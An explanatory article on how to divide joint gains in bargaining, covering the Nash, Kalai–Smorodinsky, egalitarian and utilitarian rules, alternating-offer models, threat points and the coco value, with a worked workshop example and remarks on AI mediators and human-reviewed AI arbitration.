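# Dividing joint gains and resolving conflicting preferences with an AI mediator

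## What is a joint gain, and what does a mediator have to decide?

A joint gain, or surplus, is what people can obtain together beyond what they would have without an agreement. For example, an employer and a trade union have a joint gain to divide when a strike would leave both worse off, as do two countries that could trade. Economists and philosophers have proposed exact rules for dividing joint gains, most of them since 1950, but the rules often conflict. AI systems now take part in some negotiations.

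The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its standard form. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap their belongings but have no money. Each good has a certain worth to each of them:

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
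| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him and receives things worth 9, a gain of 5. Both men gain, even though the trade creates no new goods, because they value the items differently.

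If Bill and Jack fail to agree, each keeps what he had, and this outcome is called the disagreement point. Every possible swap gives a pair of gains, one for Bill and one for Jack, and the feasible set is all the pairs that some agreement could produce. Nash also counts lotteries as agreements, such as tossing a coin to choose between two swaps. Lotteries fill the gaps between the swaps, making the set convex, which means a solid shape with no dents. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) states the whole problem using only a convex set S, which is bounded and includes its own edge, and a point s inside it for the status quo. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for any such S and s.

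### What the numbers measure

The numbers in the table are utilities, which represent how strongly someone prefers each outcome and are usually measured through gambles. In Nash's example, a Mr Smith might get a Buick or a Cadillac. If he prefers the Cadillac, we can set his utility at 0 for no car and 1 for the Cadillac. We then find the gamble between the Cadillac and no car that he considers exactly as good as getting the Buick for certain. If that gamble gives him a 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac, the Buick's utility is 0.7. The method works if Smith can rank any two prospects, ranks them consistently, always has such a matching gamble, and does not mind swapping a prospect inside a gamble for an equally good one. The utility of a gamble is then the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

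The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. If u represents Smith's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Only comparisons between steps on Smith's own scale stay the same when the scale changes. For example, the step from no car to a Buick is always a bit more than twice the step from a Buick to a Cadillac.

Nash sets each person's zero at the disagreement point, so that the numbers measure gains. The unit can still be chosen separately for each person.

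### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben share a workshop and must agree on a schedule for it. Neither may pay the other. Ana's gain is x and Ben's is y, both measured from what they would have without an agreement, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Ben can gain at most 60, however many hours he gets. They also compete for the same hours, so their gains must satisfy 3x + 4y ≤ 360. Each will refuse any agreement that makes their own gain negative.

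A schedule that gives (60, 30) brings 3x + 4y to 300, well short of the limit. Another schedule would raise Ana to 80 and leave Ben at 30, and a third would raise Ben to 45 and leave Ana at 60, so they have no reason to settle for the first. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so (60, 30) is not efficient. Neither is (20, 60), because Ben has reached his maximum but Ana could still go up to 40 without making him worse off.

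Discarding every wasteful point leaves the straight line from (40, 60) to (120, 0). Along this line, Ben loses 3 units for every 4 that Ana gains, so any move helps one and hurts the other. The points (40, 60), (80, 30) and (120, 0) are all efficient, so efficiency is no basis for choosing between them, even though (120, 0) gives Ben exactly what he would have had by walking away. An efficient point can also be worse for one person than a wasteful one. For example, Ben would much rather have the wasteful (60, 30) than the efficient (120, 0).

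Economists have long faced this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, economists such as Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave up comparing one person's utility with another's, which left them with only the Pareto principle. It ranks few real policies, because most policies hurt somebody. In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks each tried to extend it with a compensation test. In Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. But the Pareto principle is enough if the winners do pay, since everyone then gains, and without payment the losers are still worse off. The test doesn't help Ana and Ben, who have ruled out payments, so they need another principle to pick a point on the line.

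### Whose gain is larger?

We can't conclude from (80, 30) that Ana has done better than Ben, because the theory allows us to multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, which turns the same schedule into (80, 300). Ben's ceiling becomes 600 and the limit becomes 3x + 0.4y ≤ 360, but nothing in the workshop has changed, and Ana and Ben rank the schedules, and all gambles over them, exactly as before. Totals also depend on the choice of scale. The line's two ends, (40, 60) and (120, 0), add up to 100 and 120 on the original scales, which favours Ana's end, but to 640 and 120 on the new ones, which favours Ben's.

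An interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, is an extra assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds. A level comparison is the judgment that Ana is at least as well off under one schedule as Ben is under another. A unit comparison is the judgment that some change matters, for example, twice as much to Ana as to Ben. Unit comparisons require a common unit but no common zero. Setting both people's zeros at the disagreement point doesn't imply that they are equally well off there. Without a deal, Ana might be comfortable and Ben close to bankruptcy, and both would still be at 0.

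Whether such comparisons are justified depends on what the numbers stand for. If they stand for felt pleasure, comparison is hard to justify because each person directly knows only their own. If they stand for the satisfaction of preferences, one could give the same score to everyone's best outcome, and likewise for the worst. This is workable but has an awkward result. In the encyclopedia's example, a modest eater on a cheap diet counts as no worse off than someone whom only caviar will satisfy. Comparing people's resources avoids some of the trouble but no longer measures how they feel about their lives. The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected comparisons of welfare between people altogether.

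Rejecting comparisons of utility between people still leaves a way to choose among efficient outcomes, because some rules don't need such comparisons. One of them maximises the Nash product, which is the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same schedule still has the largest product. Some have nonetheless concluded from the rejection that all efficient outcomes are equally desirable, which would give Ana and Ben no basis for choosing a point on their line. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes models in which this follows because no comparison has any meaning. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues that the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but that a broader version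 is defensible.

### When money can change hands

Much of this is easier when utility is transferable, meaning that one party can give up some utility and another gains the same amount, usually through a payment of money. Nash's condition for this is that each person's utility rises roughly linearly with money over the amounts at stake.

If the values in the table of goods are in dollars and Bill and Jack have cash, the best plan is to give each good to whoever values it most. Jack gets the book, Bill gets the pen, toy and knife, and the total gain is 18 dollars. The earlier swap yielded only 17 because Bill used the ball as payment, though it was worth 2 dollars to him and only 1 to Jack. With cash, Bill keeps the ball, and they can divide the 18 dollars in any proportion they like.

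Cash would change Ana and Ben's problem just as much. If x and y were dollars, the two of them could adopt the schedule at (120, 0) and Ana could pay Ben 70, leaving them at (50, 70). Both would be better off than at (40, 60), and Ben would have more than any schedule alone can give him. The trade-off between them stays hard because side payments are banned.

Payments also seem to supply the missing comparison between people's utilities. In the essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice can exchange tokens for a cent each and Bob can exchange the same tokens for 10 million dollars each. A rule that ignores the units of utility gives each of them half the tokens. If payments are allowed, Bob takes all the tokens and shares the money with Alice. His ability to buy her tokens at a price she welcomes is evidence that he values them more. One commenter replied that utility remains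 private and incomparable whatever people pay.

That objection matters outside the example. What people will pay depends on what they can afford, so a price measures how much money a thing is worth to a buyer but not how much that money is worth to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tests based on willingness to pay tend to favour the rich for this reason. The essay partly concedes the point, since its author chose tokens so that willingness and ability to pay would coincide.

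### Splitting, allocating and choosing together

Bargaining theory treats the workshop as a gain to split, and a bargaining solution uses only the parties' utilities. This discards information that people may care about. Suppose two parties compete for an indivisible prize. In one case, either party would get a dollar if they won. In another, the first party would get one dollar and the second would get ten. Maximising the Nash product gives a fifty-fifty lottery in both cases, because the utilities differ only in their units.

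Allocating items is a different task. If Ana and Ben closed the workshop and divided the tools, each could compare the two piles. A division is envy-free when nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Checking this requires only each person's ranking of the piles, not how strongly they feel. But it does require knowing what is in the piles, so utilities alone are not enough. Giving everyone an identical bundle is always envy-free, but it is usually wasteful because people want different things.

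Sometimes there are no shares to compare, as when all the tenants of a building must live with one closing time. They then need a social choice rule, which turns individual preferences into a collective choice or ranking. A majority vote between two closing times is a simple example.

A single dispute can fit more than one of these descriptions. The workshop schedule is a stock of hours to allocate, and it is also one decision that binds both users. If we treat it as a gain to split, we consider only how much each user benefits, and someone who cares about who gets the Saturdays, or about how the decision was made, may object. In every task, the rule also depends on what people report about themselves. A rule is strategy-proof when no party can gain by misreporting preferences, and many attractive rules are not strategy-proof.

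### What a third party may do

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. People in real disputes rarely are, which is one reason to bring in a third party, who can guide the talks, propose terms or impose a decision.

Under the model law on commercial mediation from UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission on trade law, a mediator helps the parties towards a settlement but has no authority to impose one. The mediator may meet each side separately, must keep secret anything a side discloses in confidence, and may propose terms at any stage. Neither side may later cite such a proposal in court, or the other's willingness to accept it, so a party can consider an offer without weakening its case. The mediator may act as arbitrator in the same dispute only if the parties agree. The parties cannot waive the mediator's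 duty to treat them fairly, but the law contains no test of whether the proposed terms are fair.

An AI mediator, in the same sense, is an AI system that helps parties reach an agreement by guiding their talks or drafting proposals, and the parties are free to refuse. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, a September 2026 article, describes a framework by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI may sit in front of a party as its agent, beside it, behind it, or between the parties. Only AI in the last position is a mediator, because in the other three it works for one side.

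In arbitration, by contrast, the parties consent to the procedure and are then bound by the result. In November 2025 an AI arbitrator became available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), both parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, and human arbitrators then revise the outcome if necessary, authorise it and issue the award, so a human still has the power to impose the result. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases as well.

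An AI mediator without that power still has to choose. While it only guides the talks, it can ask Ana which days matter most to her, or point out that (60, 30) wastes something both could use. Once it drafts a schedule for them to sign, it has to propose a particular point. Both (40, 60) and (80, 30) are efficient, but Ana gets 40 more units under the second and Ben gets 30 more under the first. Although they can refuse either proposal, the mediator needs a reason for choosing one over the other.

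## How should two parties split a joint gain?

Ana and Ben would have little reason to accept a point on their line that a mediator chose by feel. Bargaining theorists instead work from axioms, general conditions that a bargaining solution should meet in every problem. If Ana and Ben accept the conditions and only one rule meets them all, they have a reason to accept the schedule it produces, even if one of them would have preferred another.

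### Nash's axioms

Nash's conditions for two people come to four:

1. Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome gives both people more.
2. Symmetry: if the feasible set stays the same when the two people's gains trade places, the rule gives both people the same gain.
3. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of either person's utility does not change which agreement the rule picks.
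4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks an outcome from one feasible set, it also picks that outcome from any smaller set that still contains it, as long as the disagreement point is the same.

Nash did not list scale invariance as a separate axiom, because it follows from how he defined utility. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists it alongside the other three.

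Nash proved that choosing the outcome with the largest Nash product is the only rule that meets all four conditions. On Ana and Ben's line, 3x and 4y add up to 360. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so 3x and 4y must both be 180, which gives (60, 45). The Nash product is 2,700 there, compared with 2,400 at both (40, 60) and (80, 30).

We can follow the proof using the workshop example. Scale invariance lets us count Ana's gains in units of 60 and Ben's in units of 45. Then (60, 45) becomes (1, 1), the limit 3x + 4y ≤ 360 becomes u + v ≤ 2, and Ben's ceiling of 60 becomes 4/3. Without the ceiling, the feasible set is a triangle that stays the same if Ana and Ben swap places, so efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). The ceiling cuts off one corner of the triangle but leaves (1, 1) feasible, so by independence the rule must still pick it. In the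 original units, that is (60, 45).

The same steps work for any convex set. We can rescale the set so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then lie above the line u + v = 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would be feasible by convexity and would raise the product above its maximum of 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set with its edge on that line, so the earlier argument applies.

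Maximising the product of gains amounts to comparing percentage changes. Moving from (80, 30) to (76, 33) lowers Ana's gain by 5% and raises Ben's by 10%, so the product goes up. Moving from (60, 45) to (56, 48) lowers Ana's gain and raises Ben's by the same percentage, about 6.7%, so it does not increase the product.

### The same fraction of each person's maximum

At (60, 45), Ana gets half of her maximum of 120, while Ben gets three quarters of his maximum of 60. A person's maximum here is the most they can get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that gives both people the same fraction of their maximum and makes that fraction as large as possible. For Ana and Ben, the fraction is 60 per cent, which gives (72, 36).

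Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a person must not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other person's maximum stays the same.

Nash's rule violates monotonicity because it can reduce a person's gain when the options improve for them. Suppose the workshop starts with one bench, and Ana and Ben can choose only between (0, 60), (80, 30), (120, 0) and lotteries over them, with Ana's gain listed first. Nash's rule picks (80, 30), which has the largest product of gains. They then buy a second bench, which adds the option (40, 60) and lotteries that include it. Whatever gain Ben demands, Ana can now have at least as much as before, and more if he demands over 30. Yet her gain under Nash's rule falls from 80 to 60. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both people's gains rise,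 Ana's from about 68.6 to 72 and Ben's from about 34.3 to 36.

A defender of Nash could answer that the second bench mainly reduced how much Ana has to give up to help Ben. Starting from (80, 30), giving him 3 more units used to take 8 from her, and now it takes 4. If gains and losses should be compared as percentages, it makes sense to move some way towards Ben. But Ana will still wonder why she should end up with less because the workshop improved.

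The uniqueness proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule enlarges a small set of outcomes, unlike Nash's proof, which trims a large one. If each gain is measured as a fraction of that person's maximum, (72, 36) becomes (0.6, 0.6). The four-sided set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) is symmetric, so the rule picks (0.6, 0.6). Adding all the other feasible outcomes doesn't change either person's maximum, so by monotonicity neither gets less than 0.6. Because (0.6, 0.6) is efficient, neither can get more without the other getting less.

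### Equal gains and the largest total

The egalitarian solution is simpler. It gives both people the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Setting x equal to y turns the limit into 7x = 360, so Ana and Ben get about 51.4 each.

The axioms for this rule come from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), and they are efficiency in Nash's form, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity. Translation invariance lets us move a person's zero but not change their unit. Strong monotonicity means that nobody loses when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to anyone's maximum. The proof again enlarges a small set. The square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (51.4, 51.4) is symmetric, so the rule picks (51.4, 51.4). By strong monotonicity, adding the rest of the feasible set can't lower either person's gain.

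The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. On the line, the sum is largest at (120, 0), where it is 120, so Ana gets the most she can and Ben gets nothing. The rule can even leave Ben worse off than with no agreement, because it takes no account of the disagreement point. If some schedule gave (140, −15), the rule would pick it because the total would be 125, although Ben would reject it. The usual fix is to consider only outcomes that both people would accept.

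### What happens when Ben's numbers double

Here are the four rules' choices before and after we double all of Ben's utilities, both in his old units:

| Rule | Original scale | Ben's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 45) | (60, 45) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (72, 36) | (72, 36) |
| Egalitarian | (51.4, 51.4) | (72, 36) |
| Utilitarian | (120, 0) | (40, 60) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same schedule as before, because both are scale invariant. The egalitarian rule now gives the schedule where Ana's gain is twice Ben's original gain. This happens to be the Kalai–Smorodinsky schedule, because doubling Ben's gains made both maximums 120. The utilitarian choice moves from one end of the line to the other. It switches when Ben's gains are multiplied by 4/3, where every schedule on the line has the same total and they all tie.

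If the numbers only record each person's own preferences, the last two rules change the schedule because of an arbitrary choice of scale. But suppose the numbers share a common unit, and we double Ben's because every change in the schedule matters twice as much to him as we had thought. The egalitarian rule then moves the schedule towards Ana, since Ben needs fewer hours to match her gain, while the utilitarian rule moves it towards Ben, since his hours now add more to the total. Someone who trusts the comparison between Ana and Ben still has to choose between these responses. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same schedule before and after the correction, which is a defect if the comparison is sound.

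### Do unused options matter?

Suppose a machine that only Ben uses breaks down, and his gain can no longer exceed 45. Nash's rule still picks (60, 45), which remains possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves from (72, 36) to (80, 30), because Ben's maximum has dropped to 45 while Ana's is still 120, and equal fractions of those maximums are now two thirds each. Ben loses 6 units, even though (72, 36) is still possible.

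Nash argued for independence roughly as follows. If two rational people would agree that (60, 45) is fair when no schedule is ruled out, they should be willing to promise not to pursue any schedule that gives Ben more than 45, since they wouldn't use those schedules anyway. Once they have promised, they face the capped problem, so (60, 45) must be the fair bargain there too.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, defends the axiom as a fact about bargaining games. Suppose Ana and Ben have each settled on a negotiating strategy, and neither can do better by changing it. Now remove some outcomes that these strategies don't lead to, so that anyone who tries for them ends up with no deal. This makes changing strategy no more attractive, so both keep their strategies and reach the same agreement.

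A practical argument also favors Nash's rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ben can improve his result by getting an extravagant schedule onto the list of possibilities, even if nobody expects to adopt it, so the mediator has to decide exactly how far the list should extend. Under Nash's rule, adding such a schedule changes the result only if the new set contains a larger product of the two parties' gains.

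The case for moving to (80, 30) is based on what each person gives up. Before the breakdown, Ben accepted 15 less than his maximum at (60, 45), and Ana accepted 60 less than hers. After it, (60, 45) gives Ben his maximum, while Ana still gives up half of hers. Ben could previously point to the schedules he was forgoing as his side of the compromise. On this view, those schedules were always relevant, and losing them weakens his bargaining position.

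This is a good argument when the lost options were real opportunities, but it makes the split depend heavily on each person's maximum. Ana's 120 comes from a schedule that leaves Ben with nothing, and it isn't obvious why the size of a demand he has no reason to grant should affect how much he owes her. Binmore also rejects the reasoning behind individual monotonicity, which is that better options improve a person's bargaining position. He says this is false in the bargaining games that lead to the Nash solution.

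When the machine is broken, an equal split of 51.4 is no longer possible, so the egalitarian rule picks (45, 45), although Ana could have 60 without Ben getting less. Giving her the extra 15 would break strong monotonicity, since she would drop from 60 to 51.4 when the machine was repaired. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule already breaks strong monotonicity, because the repair takes Ana from 80 to 72 even though it only adds options.

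### Bargaining by alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the bargaining itself, which axioms leave out, as a series of offers. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains the model and its variants. Two people have a dollar to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. They can go on forever, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by d, a number between 0 and 1. A patient person has a d close to 1.

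Many splits could result if people believed each other's bluffs. Rubinstein ruled out bluffs by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither person would want to abandon at any stage, including stages that the strategies never lead to. For example, a person's threat to refuse 40 cents is not credible if refusing would get them only 35 cents.

Suppose both people have the same discount factor d, and whoever makes the offer can keep a share s. Someone who refuses today makes the next offer and gets s then, which is worth ds now. Today's proposer therefore has to offer exactly ds and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − ds. The proposer gets 1/(1 + d), and the other person accepts d/(1 + d) at once. With d = 0.5 the split is two thirds to one third, and with d = 0.9 it is about 53% to 47%.

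An argument by Avner Shaked and John Sutton shows that no other split is possible. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any equilibrium. Refusing brings the other person at most dM, so the proposer can always secure 1 − dM, and m is at least that. Refusing also brings the other person at least dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

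Ana and Ben can bargain in the same way over their schedule. If d is 0.9, Ana proposes about (63.2, 42.6) when she goes first, and Ben proposes about (56.8, 47.4) when he does. In each case, the person who receives the offer gets 0.9 times what they would get by proposing next, so both offers have the same Nash product, about 2,693. As d approaches 1, the two offers move closer together. They always lie on either side of (60, 45), the point with the largest product, so they converge to it.

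Ana and Ben each try to get the best deal available, not to maximize the product of their gains, yet their bargaining leads to the Nash solution when delays between offers are short. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved this for two motives to settle, impatience and the risk that talks will collapse after a refusal. The choice of disagreement point depends on which motive is at work.

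The result doesn't hold if the dollar can only be split into whole cents and d is above 0.99, because any division can then be an equilibrium. The same happens when three people take turns to propose, if d is at least one half and all three must agree.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution can also be reached through a bargaining game, which Hervé Moulin designed in 1984. The players first bid probabilities, and the higher bidder, with a bid of p, makes the first proposal. If the other player refuses it and makes a counter-proposal that the first player accepts, a referee runs a lottery. The counter-proposal takes effect with probability p, and otherwise there is no deal. If Ana wins with a bid of 0.6, Ben can expect 0.6 × 60 = 36 from refusing and counter-proposing the deal that gives him 60, so she offers him 36 and keeps 72. Both players would rather win the auction at any lower bid and lose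 it at any higher one, so the bidding stops at 0.6. Binmore finds the rules unnatural and asks where the referee came from and why the players would obey.

### Patience is not a claim to more

So far Ana and Ben have been equally patient. If they are not, the more patient person does better. When delays are short, each person's bargaining power is inversely proportional to the rate at which they discount the future, and the outcome maximises a Nash product in which these powers are the exponents. Suppose Ben discounts twice as fast as Ana, perhaps because his rent is due. The model then predicts (80, 30). If Ana discounts twice as fast as Ben, it predicts (40, 60). Ben therefore gets 30 fewer units when he is the one in a hurry, and few people would say he deserves less because he needs money soon.

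The kind of impatience matters just as much. Suppose each round of delay costs each person a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the deal. When two people divide a dollar, the one with the lower cost then gets all of it, or nearly all if the other proposes first, however small the difference in cost. Binmore shows that, for short delays, fixed costs lead to the outcome with the largest sum of gains, where each person's gain is first divided by their own cost per round. With equal costs, Ana and Ben would end up at (120, 0), which gives Ben nothing. So if a bargaining model's result were enough to show that (60, 45) is fair, the result of a closely related model would show that (120, 0) is fair.

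Attitudes to risk also affect the split. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff the country will charge on the Union's goods, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the country wants it high. If each side's utility is linear in the tariff, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give a tariff of one half. If the country is more averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule gives one third and Kalai–Smorodinsky about 0.38. One defence of this result is that a cautious country gets 58 per cent of its maximum utility from a third of the maximum tariff. But that defence assumes that utility derived from choices between gambles is the right measure of what a country should get, which the axioms don't establish.

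Kıbrıs says that any bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give. Nash wrote of a "fair bargain", but Binmore accepts Nash's solution only as a prediction. He argues that ethical decisions require comparing people's units of utility, which Nash's axioms rule out. He mocks the argument that the solution is fair because each person gains exactly one unit after their utilities are rescaled, since the rescaling creates that equality. Binmore and colleagues likewise say that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is.

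Axioms can sometimes help a mediator justify a proposal. Scale invariance is a sensible demand when nobody can compare Ana's units of utility with Ben's, and symmetry stops the mediator from favouring either of them by name. But most of the moral case for the proposal depends on symmetry. Kıbrıs notes that a rule that always gives one chosen person everything and leaves the other at the disagreement point satisfies scale invariance, independence and even strong monotonicity. Nash justified symmetry by assuming that the bargainers have equal bargaining skill, which doesn't establish what they deserve.

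A mediator who proposes (60, 45) when Ben is under pressure to settle is setting aside a real difference in power. That may well be right, but the mediator has to justify it with a view about how to treat Ana and Ben, because Ben would get less in a model that included the pressure. The model's prediction is still useful, since Ana may refuse (60, 45) if she expects to get 80 by waiting. Binmore does use the Nash solution in his own theory of fairness, but the bargainers in it don't know which of the two people they will turn out to be, and he relies on that ignorance to make the deal fair.

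## What counts as the outcome if there is no deal?

So far Ana and Ben's fallback has been (0, 0), and Nash's rule has given them (60, 45). Suppose Ana could rent a bench across town that would be worth 20 to her. If 20 becomes her fallback, the Nash product is (x − 20)y. The limit 3x + 4y ≤ 360 can be rewritten as 3(x − 20) + 4y ≤ 300, so the product is largest when 3(x − 20) and 4y are both 150, which gives (70, 37.5). Ana gains 10 units in the workshop even though she never rents the bench. The other two rules also shift in her favor. The egalitarian choice goes from (51.4, 51.4) to about (62.9, 42.9), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice goes from (72, 36) to about (75.6, 33.3).

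Ana can get a similar result by making Ben's fallback worse. Suppose she could lock away tools he needs for his other work, without making herself worse off, and this would leave him at −20 without a deal. The product is now x(y + 20), and the rule gives about (73.3, 35).

As long as the result stays on their line, Nash's rule gives Ana half a unit more for each extra unit in her own fallback, and two thirds of a unit more for each unit she takes off Ben's. She can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt her too. If locking away the tools left each of them 20 worse off, the disagreement point would be (−20, −20) and the rule would pick about (63.3, 42.5), which is better for Ana than (60, 45).

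### Nash's model of threats

Ben has good reason to doubt that last threat. If he refused to deal, Ana would have to hurt herself to punish him, and by then she would gain nothing from it. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargaining with threats and removed this doubt by assumption. The economist John Harsanyi explains in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, that the players in Nash's cooperative games can bind themselves irrevocably to threats as well as to agreements.

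The model has two stages, which Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, set out. Both people first choose a threat, without seeing the other's choice, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. Nash's rule then picks the agreement. Suppose Ana's lockout would cost Ben 20 and herself 10, while Ben could cut off the power, which would cost Ana 20 and himself 10. If both threats were carried out, the losses would add up. The agreements would be:

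| | Ben just walks away | Ben cuts the power |
|---|---|---|
| Ana just walks away | (60, 45) | (56.7, 47.5) |
| Ana locks up the tools | (68.3, 38.8) | (65, 41.3) |

Each does better by choosing the harmful threat, whatever the other chooses, so they end up at (65, 41.3). They reach an efficient agreement and nobody touches the tools or the power, but Ben gets less than he would if neither could make threats. Every agreement in the table is on the efficient line, so a change of threat that helps one always hurts the other. Nash showed that the first stage always has an equilibrium, and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs.

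Abreu and Pearce tested whether this result still holds without a single irrevocable announcement. In their model, two parties bargain over many rounds and act in ways that affect each other while they wait, like two countries whose tariffs stay in force during trade talks. They can sign a binding contract at any time. Almost any efficient split can then be an equilibrium. But if there is a small chance that either party is a stubborn type who follows some fixed strategy regardless, then as that chance shrinks towards zero, each party can secure almost exactly the payoff from Nash's threat model. They do this by demanding that amount in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side gives in. Abreu and Pearce's later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, adds that enforcing threats is much less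 of a problem in this repeated setting than in Nash's original one. So a mediator can't assume that Ana's threat is empty just because carrying it out would hurt her.

### The coco value

When the parties can pay each other, the theory of threats becomes much simpler. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the example of two hot-dog vendors, whom we can call Carl and Dina. Each must choose between the airport, with 80 customers a day, and the beach, with 200. Carl makes 3 dollars per customer and Dina makes 1. If they go to the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits, with Carl's first, are:

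| | Dina at the airport | Dina at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Carl at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Carl at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach no matter where the other goes, so without a deal they both go there and earn 400 in total. They could earn 680 if Dina went to the airport, but only 80 of that would be hers.

Kalai and Kalai divide the 680 using what they call the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value:

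1. Take half the total profit in each cell of the table. This gives 80 and 220 in the top row, and 340 and 200 in the bottom row. Carl and Dina both want this number to be as high as possible, so they choose 340.
2. Take half of Carl's lead over Dina in each cell. This gives 40 and 20 in the top row, and 260 and 100 in the bottom row. Carl wants this number high and Dina wants it low. He does best at the beach in either column, and she then does best at the beach too, so the result is 100.
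3. Add the second number to Carl's half and subtract it from Dina's. Carl gets 440 and Dina gets 240.

In practice, Carl works at the beach, Dina works at the airport, and he pays her 160 out of his 600.

The second step is Nash's threat game in another form. With payments in money, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all split the surplus over the disagreement point equally. Carl then gets half of the 680 total plus half the difference between his fallback and Dina's, so his best threat is the one that maximizes this difference. Here both vendors threaten to go to the beach, which would leave Carl with 300 and Dina with 100. The deal adds 280 to their total, and each gets half, so Carl ends up with 440 and Dina with 240. If they could toss a coin over who gets the beach but couldn't pay each other, Nash's rule would give them only 420 and 140.

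Kalai and Kalai also show that this is the only rule that meets five conditions. First, the rule must maximise the total. Second, adding a fixed sum to someone's profit in every cell must raise their share by that sum. Third, someone who earns more than the other in every cell must end up with more. Fourth, adding an option that only mixes existing ones must change nothing. Fifth, nobody may lose by gaining a new option. The result applies only when the parties can make binding agreements with side payments and value money in proportion to its amount.

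### Should the power to harm pay?

In the vendors' example, each party threatens only what they would do anyway. Now suppose Dina could also file a false complaint with the health inspector, which would cost Carl 200 and her nothing. In the second step, Carl's half-lead at the beach would fall from 100 to 0, and the coco value would become 340 each. Being able to file the complaint would raise Dina's share by 100 a day, even if she never filed it.

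*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general version. If you gain an option that is worth nothing to you but that the other party would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, under the coco value you are entitled to 500 dollars for not using it. If people expect to divide gains this way, they all have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting each other.

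One defence of the coco value is that it measures what a player's position is worth, including the power to harm others. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman) describes its more general solution as an evaluation of this kind, which takes account of the players' ability to make threats. But *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) addresses much of its argument to an arbitrator who wants a fair outcome as well as an efficient one. The defence fails for that arbitrator, because measuring Dina's leverage accurately doesn't justify making Carl pay for it.

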